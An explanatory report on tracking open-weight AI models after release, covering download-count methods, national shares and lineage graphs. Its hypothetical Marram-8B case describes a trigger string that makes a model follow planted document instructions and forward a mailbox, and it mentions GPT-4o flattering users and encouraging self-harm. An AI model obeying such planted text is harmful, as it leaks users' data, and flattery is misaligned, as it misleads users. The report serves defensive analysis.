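# Tracking AI models after their weights are published, and the disclosure rules that tracking needs

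## What spreads when a model is published, and what a tracker wants to know

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model behaves. Whoever has the weights can run the model, because free software exists for almost any common design.

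Most people use AI models through an app that sends their text to the developer's computers and returns an answer, so they never hold the model's weights. Some developers put the weights online for anyone to download, usually through a repository, a website that hosts models, such as Hugging Face or ModelScope. A model released this way is called open-weight, whatever its licence and whether or not its training data and code are public. People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates how much is public, because the training data and code stay private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, describes seven levels of access to a model, and others can obtain the weights only at the last three.

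Tracking an open-weight model means finding out how far it has spread since its release, which later models people have made from it, and which products run it. Nobody keeps a register of copies, so trackers have to rely on indirect evidence.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own machines. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version without users having to do anything. Later that year, OpenAI published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have withdrawn the file and posted a better one, but every copy already downloaded would have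 kept working as before.

Once someone downloads a model, the developer can no longer monitor or limit the use of that copy, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards or shut the model down, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Removing the files from a repository puts a real obstacle in the way of casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a determined person can find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions dark-web forums among the channels. A developer who keeps a model closed can still publish it later, but publication can't be undone.

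*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concedes that developers of closed models also have only a narrow view of what happens downstream. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. A company selling access may not know that one of its accounts belongs to a firm that resells the answers to a hospital, but it can at least contact that firm.

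### A flaw, and nobody to write to

In a hypothetical case, a company publishes Marram-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, and it becomes popular. Ten months later, a researcher discovers that a particular rare string of characters, anywhere in a document the model reads, makes the model ignore its instructions and follow the document's instead. An attacker could put the string in an email and get an office assistant that runs on Marram to forward the whole mailbox. The flaw is in the weights, and no setting turns it off. The company trains a corrected version within a week, but it also has to work out whom to warn.

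It can post a notice on Marram's page in the repository, but people who downloaded the file in the spring have no reason to look at that page again, and people who bought a product containing Marram have never seen the page.

Something similar happened with ordinary software in December 2021, when a severe vulnerability became public in Log4j, a free component that records what a program does. Developers had built it into thousands of other packages. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, found that defenders lost time because there was no comprehensive "customer list" for Log4j and no list of the systems that contained it. The organisations that coped best already knew where they used it. One federal department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response.

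Warnings about AI models often fail to spread with them too. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched for uses of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. They found references to 3,757 of them in 5,040 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and projects that referred to flagged models had released 185 software packages. The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned descendants and appeared in 1,239 hosted apps, but the warnings stayed attached to the original models. One small text-sentiment classifier accounted for 449 of the projects, 82 of the apps and 24 of the descendants.

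The study's flags concern dangers in the file, such as formats that can run an attacker's code on loading, not learned behaviour like Marram's. The flagged model with the most references was a dummy that programmers use in automated tests. The search covered only public code, so private products are missing. The study measures how widely a warning would have to spread, not how many people were harmed.

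### The ways a model travels

Marram can spread in three ways without any change to its weights. Someone can download the model and upload it again under another name, a cloud company can run it on its own machines and charge for each request, or a software firm can build it into a product, such as a tool that drafts letters for clinics. The flaw is present in all three cases, but outsiders are much more likely to recognize the model in some than in others. Anyone can check a renamed copy by its checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents and not its name, although converting the file to another format changes the checksum without changing the weights. The cloud company's customers see only the model's answers. The clinic may not know that its tool contains a language model, or whose model it is.

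Tracking also depends on who owns the machines. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local hosting, on one's own hardware, from managed hosting, where another organisation runs the infrastructure. A managed host has customer accounts and could write to all of them in an afternoon, but nobody except the owner can see that a laptop is running Marram offline.

The other routes either change the weights or do not carry them over. When people alter a model's weights to make a new model, the new model is a derivative, and the one they started from is its base model.

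Quantisation, the mildest change, stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. According to Solaiman and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, needs at least 810 gigabytes of graphics memory at 16 bits per weight and 405 at 8 bits. Rounding changes most of the weights slightly but leaves the model's behaviour mostly the same, so Marram's trigger would very probably still work.

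Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. It usually changes the weights only slightly relative to their original values, so the base model remains recognisable. Its effect on behaviour is less predictable. A few harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and Tse and colleagues report that even harmless data can accidentally weaken it. Fine-tuning may therefore remove a trait the developer wanted and leave an unwanted one in place, and only testing the particular derivative can show whether it has. Repair is also harder than it was for Log4j. If a firm fine-tuned Marram's old weights, the corrected weights don't fix the firm's model. The firm has to repeat its fine-tuning on the new version or find some other fix.

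An adapter gets a similar effect from a small separate file. In the common method known as low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the base's weights stay fixed, and for a grid of weights W the file supplies two thin grids, B and A, whose product gets added on:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The adapter file contains none of Marram's weights, but the adapter is useless without its base model, so anyone who runs it is also running Marram, including the flaw.

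Merging combines several models into one. The simplest method averages their weights, and it works best when the parents share an ancestor. According to *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), this is because averaging two models that started from the same weights produces a model whose internal signals are close to the average of theirs. The merged model keeps something of each parent, sometimes including a hidden flaw, and the paper is about defending against such inherited flaws. Because a merged model has two or more parents, a family tree that allows only one parent per model cannot represent it.

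Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, which passes on abilities without copying any weights. Alongside its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released smaller distilled versions, some of which fit on a personal computer. It made the version with eight billion weights by training one of Meta's Llama models on text that R1 had produced, so the weights descend from Llama and much of the reasoning skill comes from R1. Marram's flaw would probably not pass to a model distilled from it if the trigger string never appeared in the training text, but that is a guess and would need testing.

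People also chain these steps. The clinic's letter tool might call a hosted service that runs a quantised merge of two fine-tuned Marrams under a name that doesn't indicate any of these steps.

### Four questions

"Where has the model gone?" is really several questions, and different people ask them.

A tracker may want to know how many copies of a model exist. Trade and industrial policy depends on this count. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese and that an American withdrawal would leave the global market to them. That argument depends on how widely people have adopted each country's models. Economists who study the benefits of open release want the same count. Marram's developer could use it to judge the size of the problem, but not to find the copies. The count is also a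 poor measure of use, because a copy may sit unused on a disk and a large model is expensive to start running. Solaiman and colleagues put the cost of the graphics processors for Llama 3.1 405B at $200,000 or more.

A tracker also wants to know which models descend from this one, and by what steps. The record of this is the model's lineage. Anyone warning users about a flaw needs it early, because each derivative has its own users, who may never have heard of Marram. People who study misuse need it too. Casper and colleagues point out that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. If an uploader has declared no base model, or somebody doubts the declaration, the tracker needs a provenance test, a procedure for deciding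 whether one model descends from another. Such a test can miss a real descendant or produce a false positive, in which unrelated models are identified as related. A false positive is more serious in a licence dispute, where it is a false accusation, than in a flaw warning, where it wastes a week of somebody's time.

Security staff mostly want to know where the model runs. An organisation that uses a model in its own product or operations is a deployer, and a deployer who buys software may not know which models came with it. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) reports on guidance that urges organisations to verify a model's origin before testing it. An AI bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of the models, data and software used to build a product, would help. With such a list, the clinic's supplier could find Marram by searching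 for it, if whoever wrote the list knew the lineage.

Who uses the model, and for what, is the most intrusive question and often the most important. Misuse investigators ask it, as do researchers studying whether open models help speakers of small languages or hospitals that must keep data on their own premises. The answer also helps decide whom to warn first. Marram's flaw is an emergency in an assistant that reads email from strangers but hardly matters in a program that summarises its owner's notes.

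Much of the official work on "monitoring" covers only part of this. Monitoring a system you know you have is a different task from finding out who has one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information used in monitoring after release: how firms integrate and use a model, how people use particular applications, and what impacts and incidents follow. These bear on the last two questions, and the paper treats tracing models separately, as forensics. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, expressly leaves out adoption and the "diffusion of AI models". Yet in 2024 a sister agency, NTIA, had recommended in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that the government monitor open models and hold off on restricting them.

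### What developers report about tracking

Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, and three of them concern provenance. The first is how to make watermarks last. A watermark is a mark that someone deliberately puts into a model or its outputs to recognise it later, and ordinary modifications such as fine-tuning or quantisation can make it undetectable. The second is how to infer an unmarked model's heritage from its fingerprint, the existing traits that set it and its descendants apart from other models. With the methods the paper reviews, charting a whole repository such as Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise comparisons, and merged models remain largely unaddressed. The third is proof of training, a cryptographic record that a developer trained a model in the way it claims. Producing this record still takes far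 too much computation for large models.

They also read the technical reports and model cards (the descriptive pages that accompany a release) for 16 models to check what safeguards developers say they use. Ten were language models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They chose these by taking the most popular model or model family from each of the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads, as of 15 October 2025, among those that had released general-purpose models that year. The other six were image and video generators that earlier studies had linked to deepfakes. They graded how much the documents said about five kinds of safeguard, from no mention to a dedicated section or paper. Six of the ten language models had at least a sentence on filtering harmful training data, and one, gpt-oss, had a paper on what happens when somebody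 fine-tunes it for harm. None of the 16 had anything on provenance as a safety measure.

The survey warns that developers may have tracking methods they don't document. A developer that had marked its weights would have some reason not to disclose it, since publicity helps anyone who wants to remove the mark. The documents it covers are also more than a year old. The survey found no staged releases either, but in August 2026 Z.AI, whose GLM-4.5 was among the 16 models surveyed, gave vetted security partners GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. The framework Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI now also recommends provenance techniques, though it describes the methods for monitoring open models after release as still underdeveloped.

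The UK AI Security Institute's August 2025 post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares model provenance to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though a careful offender can evade it. The institute's technical staff expected the main obstacle to be getting provenance techniques built into the platforms that distribute models, so better techniques may not be the main need.

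## Counting downloads and copies

The platforms that distribute models already publish the number of downloads on each model's page. Most estimates of how far an open-weight model has spread start from this number, usually Hugging Face's, because Hugging Face is the main repository worldwide.

### What adds one to the counter

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files. Marram-8B might have four files of weights, a vocabulary file for splitting text into pieces, and a short file named config.json that describes the model's layout. If the site counted every file, one person's download of Marram would count as six. Hugging Face therefore counts only requests for a few representative "query files". According to its *Models Download Stats*, the usual query file is config.json, but the makers of particular software libraries can choose others.

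When someone loads Marram, a program on their machine requests config.json from Hugging Face's server, which adds one to the download count. The machine reports nothing further, so the count doesn't show whether the model ever ran. The server counts both GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which fetch only details such as its size and version. Programs send HEAD requests to check whether their copy is up to date, so a machine can raise the count without downloading anything.

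GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, is counted differently, with each file adding one download. Uploaders often put several quantised versions in one folder, so anyone who copies the whole folder adds one download for each version. Downloads can also be undercounted, because code that fetches only the weights and skips the query file may add nothing, according to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*

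Here is what these rules would do to Marram's count in some invented cases:

| Event | Machines that gain a copy | Added to the count |
|---|---|---|
| A student downloads Marram to a laptop | 1 | 1 |
| An automated test fetches it afresh every night for a year | 1 at a time, briefly | 365 |
| A program starts 50 times from a stored copy and checks config.json each time | 0 | 50 |
| A hobbyist copies a folder of ten GGUF versions | 1 | 10, on the page of whoever made them |
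| A script fetches only the weight files | 1 | 0 |
| A bank downloads Marram once and copies it to 3,000 computers | 3,000 | 1 |

Automated software tests commonly inflate download counts. Teams run them whenever they change their code, often on a rented machine that starts empty, downloads everything it needs and is then erased. Small models suit these tests because they load quickly, so their counts are inflated most. Cloud companies also commonly keep a stored copy, or cache, of popular models and serve their own customers from it, so those downloads are missing from the original site's count.

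Hugging Face could remove some of the repeats from its model counts, as it already does for datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, all the files that one internet address fetches within five minutes count as a single download. The documentation for models has no such rule. Grouping by address would still miscount some downloads. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face points out that rented machines change addresses and that some users hide theirs behind a VPN, a service that replaces the user's address with its own.

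### Counters that run backwards

The public can see two download totals for each model, one for the past 30 days and one for all time. There is no public history, so anyone who wants to plot downloads over time has to save the all-time total every day and subtract the previous day's total.

In June 2026 a user found that Hugging Face's all-time download totals were falling for several public models. According to the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), the count for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days. Over the same period, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's count fell by 10.4% and a larger Qwen model's fell by 3.6%. Hugging Face staff replied that they knew about the issue and were working on it. Another user sensibly advised recording such a drop as a revision of the counter and leaving that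 day's downloads blank.

Published summaries sometimes conflict too. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) said that about half of its more than two million models had fewer than 200 downloads each, leaving roughly a million with 200 or more. Its summer report, as covered by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), put 85.6% of 2.96 million models below 200 by the end of July, leaving about 426,000 with 200 or more. A model's lifetime download total shouldn't fall, so unless uploaders deleted models in huge numbers, the two reports either used different counting methods or covered different sets of models.

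A publisher can buy more detailed data on its own models. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes an add-on to the most expensive subscription that logs every request, with the time, the country, the program that made it and a scrambled code for the user or IP address. Marram's developer could use these logs to separate HEAD requests from real fetches and to count distinct users. It still couldn't contact those users, because nobody can turn the codes back into names. The logs also cover only what the developer itself published.

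### Two studies of the same website

*Economies of Open Intelligence* has the more carefully cleaned data of the two large studies. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, obtained the company's internal weekly records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads, about 2.2 billion.

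Even after this cleaning, models from before 2023 took a suspiciously large share of downloads because old software kept fetching them. The team's example is vLLM, a popular program for running language models, whose automated tests download a small model called OPT-125M that hardly anyone uses. For most of their results, they counted a download only if it came within a year of the model's creation. This filter suits a study of what is popular now, but it would work badly for warning users about a flaw, since a hospital that still runs a two-year-old model would disappear from the data.

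Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from Chinese organisations took 17.1% of downloads and those from American ones 15.8%. Unaffiliated individuals (33.8%) and international or online groups (23.8%) both had larger shares. The leading developer, with 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, a group that converts other people's models into convenient formats and has trained no well-known model of its own. DeepSeek had 9.6% and Alibaba's Qwen 4.6%.

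In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) asked a narrower question and got much more lopsided answers. They tracked about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT, excluding image generators and the small models that search engines use to compare texts. Hugging Face gave them monthly figures for six leading developers from November 2023 to 10 July 2025. Since then, their own program has recorded the public totals daily.

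By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. The Chinese total had passed the American one in late July 2025. Qwen alone had 942 million downloads, and Meta's Llama had 476 million. Small models accounted for many of the downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models were downloaded 32.9 million times, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined.

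Lambert and Brand's correction for automated traffic is weaker. For the older data, they used the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of a model's daily downloads. If that half lies between 10,000 and 14,000, the range is 4,000, and in the usual form of the rule any day more than 2.5 ranges above the middle half, here 24,000, is an outlier. The rule catches sudden spikes but misses a test that fetches the same model every night. They also applied the filter only to the data up to July 2025, so the later months, which include the steepest part of the Chinese rise and most of the widening gap, are raw counts. The regional figures add up to 2.04 billion, but they also give "over 3 billion" for all the models they track, without explaining the difference.

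Their report contains a useful correction for a different problem. Small models collect far more downloads than large ones and old models more than new ones, so raw totals say little about whether a new release is doing well. Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of a standard competitor:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) ÷ C₁₀(b, t)

The Relative Adoption Metric divides a model's downloads since release by the tenth-highest total, at the same age, among reference models in its size class. Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads after a week, and the tenth-ranked model of its size had 24,000, so it scored about 7. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months, which is exceptional for its size. The newsletter Interconnects continues to score new releases in its *Artifacts Hub*, which gave Z.AI's GLM-5.3, released in September 2026, a score of 3.4 after seven days. The metric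 makes comparisons fairer, but the download counts it uses still include repeated automated downloads.

### Why the published shares disagree

The best-known figure comes from Hugging Face's spring report, which put Chinese models at 41% of the past year's downloads. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%. In August, the trade press was still quoting the 41% as current, for example Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face CEO*.

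Longpre and colleagues put China's share of downloads at 17.1%, while Hugging Face puts it at 41%. The difference seems to come mostly from dividing by different totals. Longpre and colleagues could assign only 42.4% of downloads to any country, because the rest were of models from unaffiliated people and online groups. Excluding those downloads raises China's share to 40% and the American share from 15.8% to 37%, very close to Hugging Face's figures for the two countries. This explanation is likely but unproven, because the periods differ by half a year and Hugging Face's report doesn't explain its method.

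| Source and basis | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, all downloads of models created August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The same data, without uploaders who have no country | 40% | 37% |
| Hugging Face's spring report, year to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand, leading language models, total to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| The same data, increase from March 2025 to March 2026 only | 62% | 32% |

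The second row and the last two are calculations from the published figures.

Timing is one large reason *The ATOM Report* gives a higher Chinese share. About 65% of Qwen's downloads came after August 2025, when the data of Longpre and colleagues end. The choice of models matters at least as much, because Lambert and Brand exclude models such as small ones built to compare sentences. According to 华尔街见闻, models with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads of models whose size is known, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. Many of the small ones are not chatbots. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that, in a July 2026 snapshot, a single small model for comparing sentences had 9.1% of the downloads among the 3,000 most popular models.

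When someone downloads a converted copy of a Qwen model from lmstudio-community, the download counts for lmstudio-community unless the analyst traces the copy back to Qwen. Longpre and colleagues do this for some of their charts. Tracing requires a family tree of models, which a later section describes.

In all of these figures, "country" means the country of the model's developer, so a German company that downloads Qwen adds to China's share. None of the percentages show where the models run.

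The newest figures, from late 2026, fit the earlier pattern but don't settle the question. In October, The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) put Qwen's share of language-model downloads at half and reported a fall in Meta's from 30% to 5%. The site is machine-run, so these numbers need checking, though the Qwen figure is close to the 46% that follows from Lambert and Brand's totals. Hugging Face's fall report came out on 30 November. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), it counts over three million public models and finds Chinese ones in most of the top places for popularity. The report measures popularity by likes, which users can give without downloading a model. Among new American releases, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had reached 2.44 million downloads and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B 1.25 million.

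The same article reports that in September, software agents created about one in seven new repositories on the site. Agents that upload models presumably download them too. If so, the automated part of the download count is probably growing.

### Copies the counter never sees

Lambert and Brand acknowledge that the main gaps in their data are other repositories and the copies that companies make after a single download. They argue that the broad trends hold anyway because their other usage data show them too. This argument is reasonable for ranking large model families, but it doesn't help estimate how many copies of one model exist.

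Some of the missing copies are on sites that have their own download counters. ModelScope, Alibaba's repository, shows downloads for each model, as does the catalogue of Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer. A tracker can record these numbers daily, as with Hugging Face. Adding the three sites' numbers together is risky because each site sets its own definition of a download and one person may use all three. It is safer to report the numbers side by side and watch whether they rise together.

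A mirror is a website that copies another and serves the same files, often for people who have trouble reaching the original. Some mirrors forward each request to the original site, which can then count it. Others store the files and serve them directly, so ten thousand downloads may appear on Hugging Face as one. Only the mirror's operator has the real number. An outside tracker can still confirm that a mirror holds Marram by fetching the file and comparing its checksum with the original's.

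File-sharing networks such as BitTorrent have no central server, and each person who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. Meta's first Llama model spread this way in March 2023, although Meta had given the weights only to approved researchers. The network has to reveal the IP addresses currently sharing a file so that people can find each other. An investigator can therefore join, collect the addresses every hour and count the distinct ones. The count gives a rough idea of current sharing, but it misses everyone who finished and left before the investigator started, and a VPN can make many people look like one.

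Copies inside company networks are the hardest to count and probably matter most, because companies use them for paid work. No public source shows these copies. A company can search its own disks, and a cloud provider can look up which customers have started a model from its catalogue. The sections on disclosure cover whether either should have to share what it finds.

Use can also be measured directly, at least in part. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to whichever company hosts the model they want, counts the tokens (pieces of words) that each model processes. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's share in OpenRouter's data fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero that August, although Llama was still among the most downloaded families. The data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so the zero means that no Llama model made the list. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash,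 released in December 2025, had 27.2% of the tokens in January 2026 without a similarly high share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter's data but decided against using them, because its customers are a limited group and lean towards models that are hard to get as a service elsewhere. The data are best used to show that downloads and use can diverge, not to measure either country's share.

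### From downloads to machines, and from machines to people

Suppose that Marram's page shows 1,000,000 downloads, and that its developer wants to know how many machines fetched it. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Say 60% of the downloads are automated repeats, and each remaining machine fetched the model four times, perhaps after updates or reinstallations. Then:

machines = 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.6) ÷ 4 = 100,000

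Estimating the number of machines from a public download count requires guessing what share of the downloads are repeats and how many times each machine fetched the model. For a count of one million, if 90% of the downloads are repeats and each machine fetched the model ten times, there are 10,000 machines. If 30% are repeats and each machine fetched it an average of 1.5 times, there are about 467,000.

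Data on the second assumption exist for other kinds of software. Bioconductor, a repository of programs for biologists, publishes the number of distinct internet addresses alongside the number of downloads. *Download stats for software package ExperimentHubData* (2026) shows 3.7 downloads per address in January 2026 and 1.3 in November. If the ratio for one package can change that much within a year, a single ratio for all AI models isn't credible. Hugging Face could also publish the number of distinct addresses for each model, which would remove some of the guesswork without identifying anybody.

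Even a perfect count of machines is a poor guide to how many people use a model. If one of the 100,000 machines is a powerful server running at 10,000 tokens a second, it produces 864 million tokens a day. At 300 tokens per short answer, that is 2.9 million answers a day, or nearly three each for a million people, provided their requests are spread through the day. If the server has a million users and each of the other 99,999 machines is a laptop with one user, about 91% of the people using Marram depend on that server. It may have added one to the download count, or nothing if its owner got the file from a colleague.

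### What an analyst may conclude

A model may have more or fewer copies than its download count, because people pass copies on and automated systems download the same model repeatedly. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger for any single model, so a download count can't support statements such as "a million people use Marram" or "at least 100,000 companies have it". A low count doesn't show that a model is rare either, because its users may have got it from a converted copy, a mirror or a cloud provider.

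Hugging Face's *HF Data for Research* recommends using download counts for trends and relative comparisons, but warns against using them for fine rankings or absolute numbers. A twentyfold difference between two models of similar size and age is very likely real, but one company's test system could account for a 10% difference. An analyst who follows a trend should save the raw totals, check that the site hasn't changed its rules, and state the denominator of any percentages.

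Governments most often ask how Chinese and American models compare, and the evidence on this is fairly good but limited. In the year or so to early 2026, Chinese developers' models were downloaded from Hugging Face more than American developers' models, and this holds across very different methods. The size of the lead varies widely, from about 8% in the data of Longpre and colleagues to over 90% in the last year of Lambert and Brand's data. Neither figure measures shares of global AI use, most of which doesn't involve downloading a model from a repository.

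Marram's million downloads are useful to its developer too, because they justify a public warning through the press and the security agencies as well as a notice on the model's page. But a count of 500 would not justify keeping quiet, since the supplier of the clinic's letter tool could have made one of those downloads.

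## Reconstructing family trees from what uploaders declare

A warning about Marram's flaw also has to reach the people who use its derivatives, so the developer needs a list of those derivatives. Hugging Face already has much of that list because uploaders can declare which model they started from.

### The base-model field

A model card on Hugging Face can open with a few lines written for software, including a "base_model" field. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, an uploader enters the identifier of one public model, or a list of several if the new model is a merge. The site then shows the base on the new model's page and lets anyone search for all the models that list a given base.

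Hugging Face labels each link as a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantised version or a merge. It normally infers the label, but the uploader can set it. Hugging Face has no label for distillation, so a model trained on Marram's answers would have either no link to Marram or a misleading one.

The merge label also covers models that nobody merged in the usual sense. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows a sample family in which Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B has merge links to a Google model that processes images and a Qwen model that processes text. Eagle contains both models, whose weights can't be averaged because their designs differ.

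Uploaders can leave the base-model field blank or enter any public model, and the documentation describes no check that the weights come from the declared base. But many programs for training and converting models fill in parts of the card automatically. An adapter's settings file also normally contains the base's name, because a program needs it to load the right model with the adapter.

A related field, "new_version", would let Marram's developer link to the corrected model from Marram's own page, but the link wouldn't appear on the pages of derivatives.

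### From records to a graph

A tracker starts by collecting the record of every public model through Hugging Face's API, which gives programs direct access to the site's data. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) did this for 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. The API returns at most 1,000 models at a time, so their program requested the records in batches. Without the text of the model cards, the records took up about 500 megabytes. In a later, larger collection, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) gathered 2,942,466 records for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*.

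The next step is to read each record's tags, which include the base and usually the type of link. If a model had no such tag, Wei and colleagues looked in the adapter's settings and then in other parts of the card. For every base they found, they drew an arrow from the newer model (the child) to the older one (the parent) and labelled it with the type of link.

The result is a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. A parent has to exist before its child, so if following the arrows leads back to the starting point, a record is wrong. Wei and colleagues deleted links from a model to itself and links whose type they couldn't determine.

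Some invented uploads show what a tracker has to deal with:

| Upload | Base in its record | What the tracker does |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic-Letters-8B | Marram-8B | Draws a fine-tune arrow to Marram |
| Marram-8B-GGUF | Marram-8B | Draws a quantised arrow to Marram |
| Dune-Mix-8B | Clinic-Letters-8B and an unrelated model | Draws two merge arrows |
| Heron-8B | Marram's former name | Looks up the current name, then draws the arrow |
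| Plover-8B | A model that its owner has deleted | Draws an arrow to a placeholder |
| Tern-8B | A temporary folder on the uploader's computer | Draws nothing and marks the model for checking |

Merges need the most care. Laufer and colleagues left them out of their main analysis and, when measuring depth, followed only the first parent listed. That keeps the graph a simple tree, but the order of the list may be arbitrary. Anyone tracing Marram's flaw has to follow the arrows for every listed parent.

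Renamed models are usually a minor problem. Hugging Face redirects visitors from the old name to the new one, but a child's record can keep the old name, and a program that doesn't follow the redirect will then count one parent as two. Deleted models are a worse problem because their records disappear with them. A placeholder for a deleted parent can still show that two surviving models share it. Saving a dated copy of all the records every month preserves the rest of the information.

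### Wide families and a few long chains

One of the smaller families in Laufer and colleagues' data descends from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. Granite has 18 children, including 13 quantised versions and five fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes have children of their own.

Most of the graph has this shape, with many children close to the original model and few long lines of descent. The team recorded 191,072 fine-tuning links. Their counts of family patterns imply that about 21% of the fine-tunes have a recorded grandparent and 6% a great-grandparent. They also imply that the average fine-tune has about 1,250 siblings, because a few base models have very many children. The image generator FLUX.1-dev has the most children.

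A few chains are nearly 40 generations long. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) also reports chains of up to 40, in a collection of 109,211 models. Perhaps chains this long are single training projects that someone uploaded stage by stage. In that collection, 161 base models accounted for 90.1% of the models, so knowing a few hundred base models well helps a lot in tracking the rest.

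Wei and colleagues collected 2,556,240 records on 3 February 2026 and found a valid link for 750,495 models. Their cleaned graph has 685,139 models and 682,785 links:

| Type of model | Number |
|---|---|
| Base models with no recorded parent | 61,386 |
| Fine-tunes | 243,502 |
| Adapters | 270,177 |
| Quantised versions | 124,908 |
| Merges | 14,455 |

The rows add up to slightly more than the total, so some models must be in two of them.

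The team wanted to know whether people build on derivatives or go back to the originals. They adapted an index that researchers use to study scientific papers. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is:

MDI = (X − Z) ÷ (X + Y + Z)

For a derivative such as Clinic-Letters, X is the number of later models built on it but not on its parent, Marram. Y is the number built on both, and Z is the number built on Marram but not on Clinic-Letters. The main analysis counts models released within 90 days. The Model Disruption Index is (X − Z) ÷ (X + Y + Z), so with X = 3, Y = 1 and Z = 2 it is 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17. It would be 1 if all the later models were built on Clinic-Letters but not on Marram, and −1 if all were built on Marram but not on Clinic-Letters.

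The average score across 29,286 derivatives that had children of their own was −0.53, and the most common score was close to −1. Developers therefore mostly return to the original model. Scores above zero were common only among models with roughly 150 children or more.

The index probably exaggerates the pattern. A famous parent attracts so many new models that almost any of its children will score near −1. Some uploaders may also build on a stranger's fine-tune and declare only the famous original, which moves a model from X to Z. But the depth figures from Laufer and colleagues also support the pattern. If Marram's developer can reach only some of the derivatives, the direct children are the best place to start.

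Families also differ by type of model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) mapped about 63,000 models and found merging to be about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. The language models formed deep, tangled families, whereas the family of Flux image generators was large but simple. A tracker who ignores merges will therefore miss far more of Marram's family than of Flux's.

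### What a child inherits

Laufer and colleagues also compared the records of related models, giving more weight to unusual terms. Relatives resembled each other more than random pairs did, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Fine-tuned models evidently change in similar ways, because siblings that changed at random would each drift in their own direction and end up closer to their parent than to each other.

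The child's declared task differed from the parent's on 23% of links. Its licence differed on 15%, which matters for the legal duties covered in a later section. Lists of supported languages shrank, usually towards English alone. Derivatives' model cards were about half as long as their parents', and around 30% of derivatives had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Software that fills in every card the same way probably explains part of the similarity between siblings.

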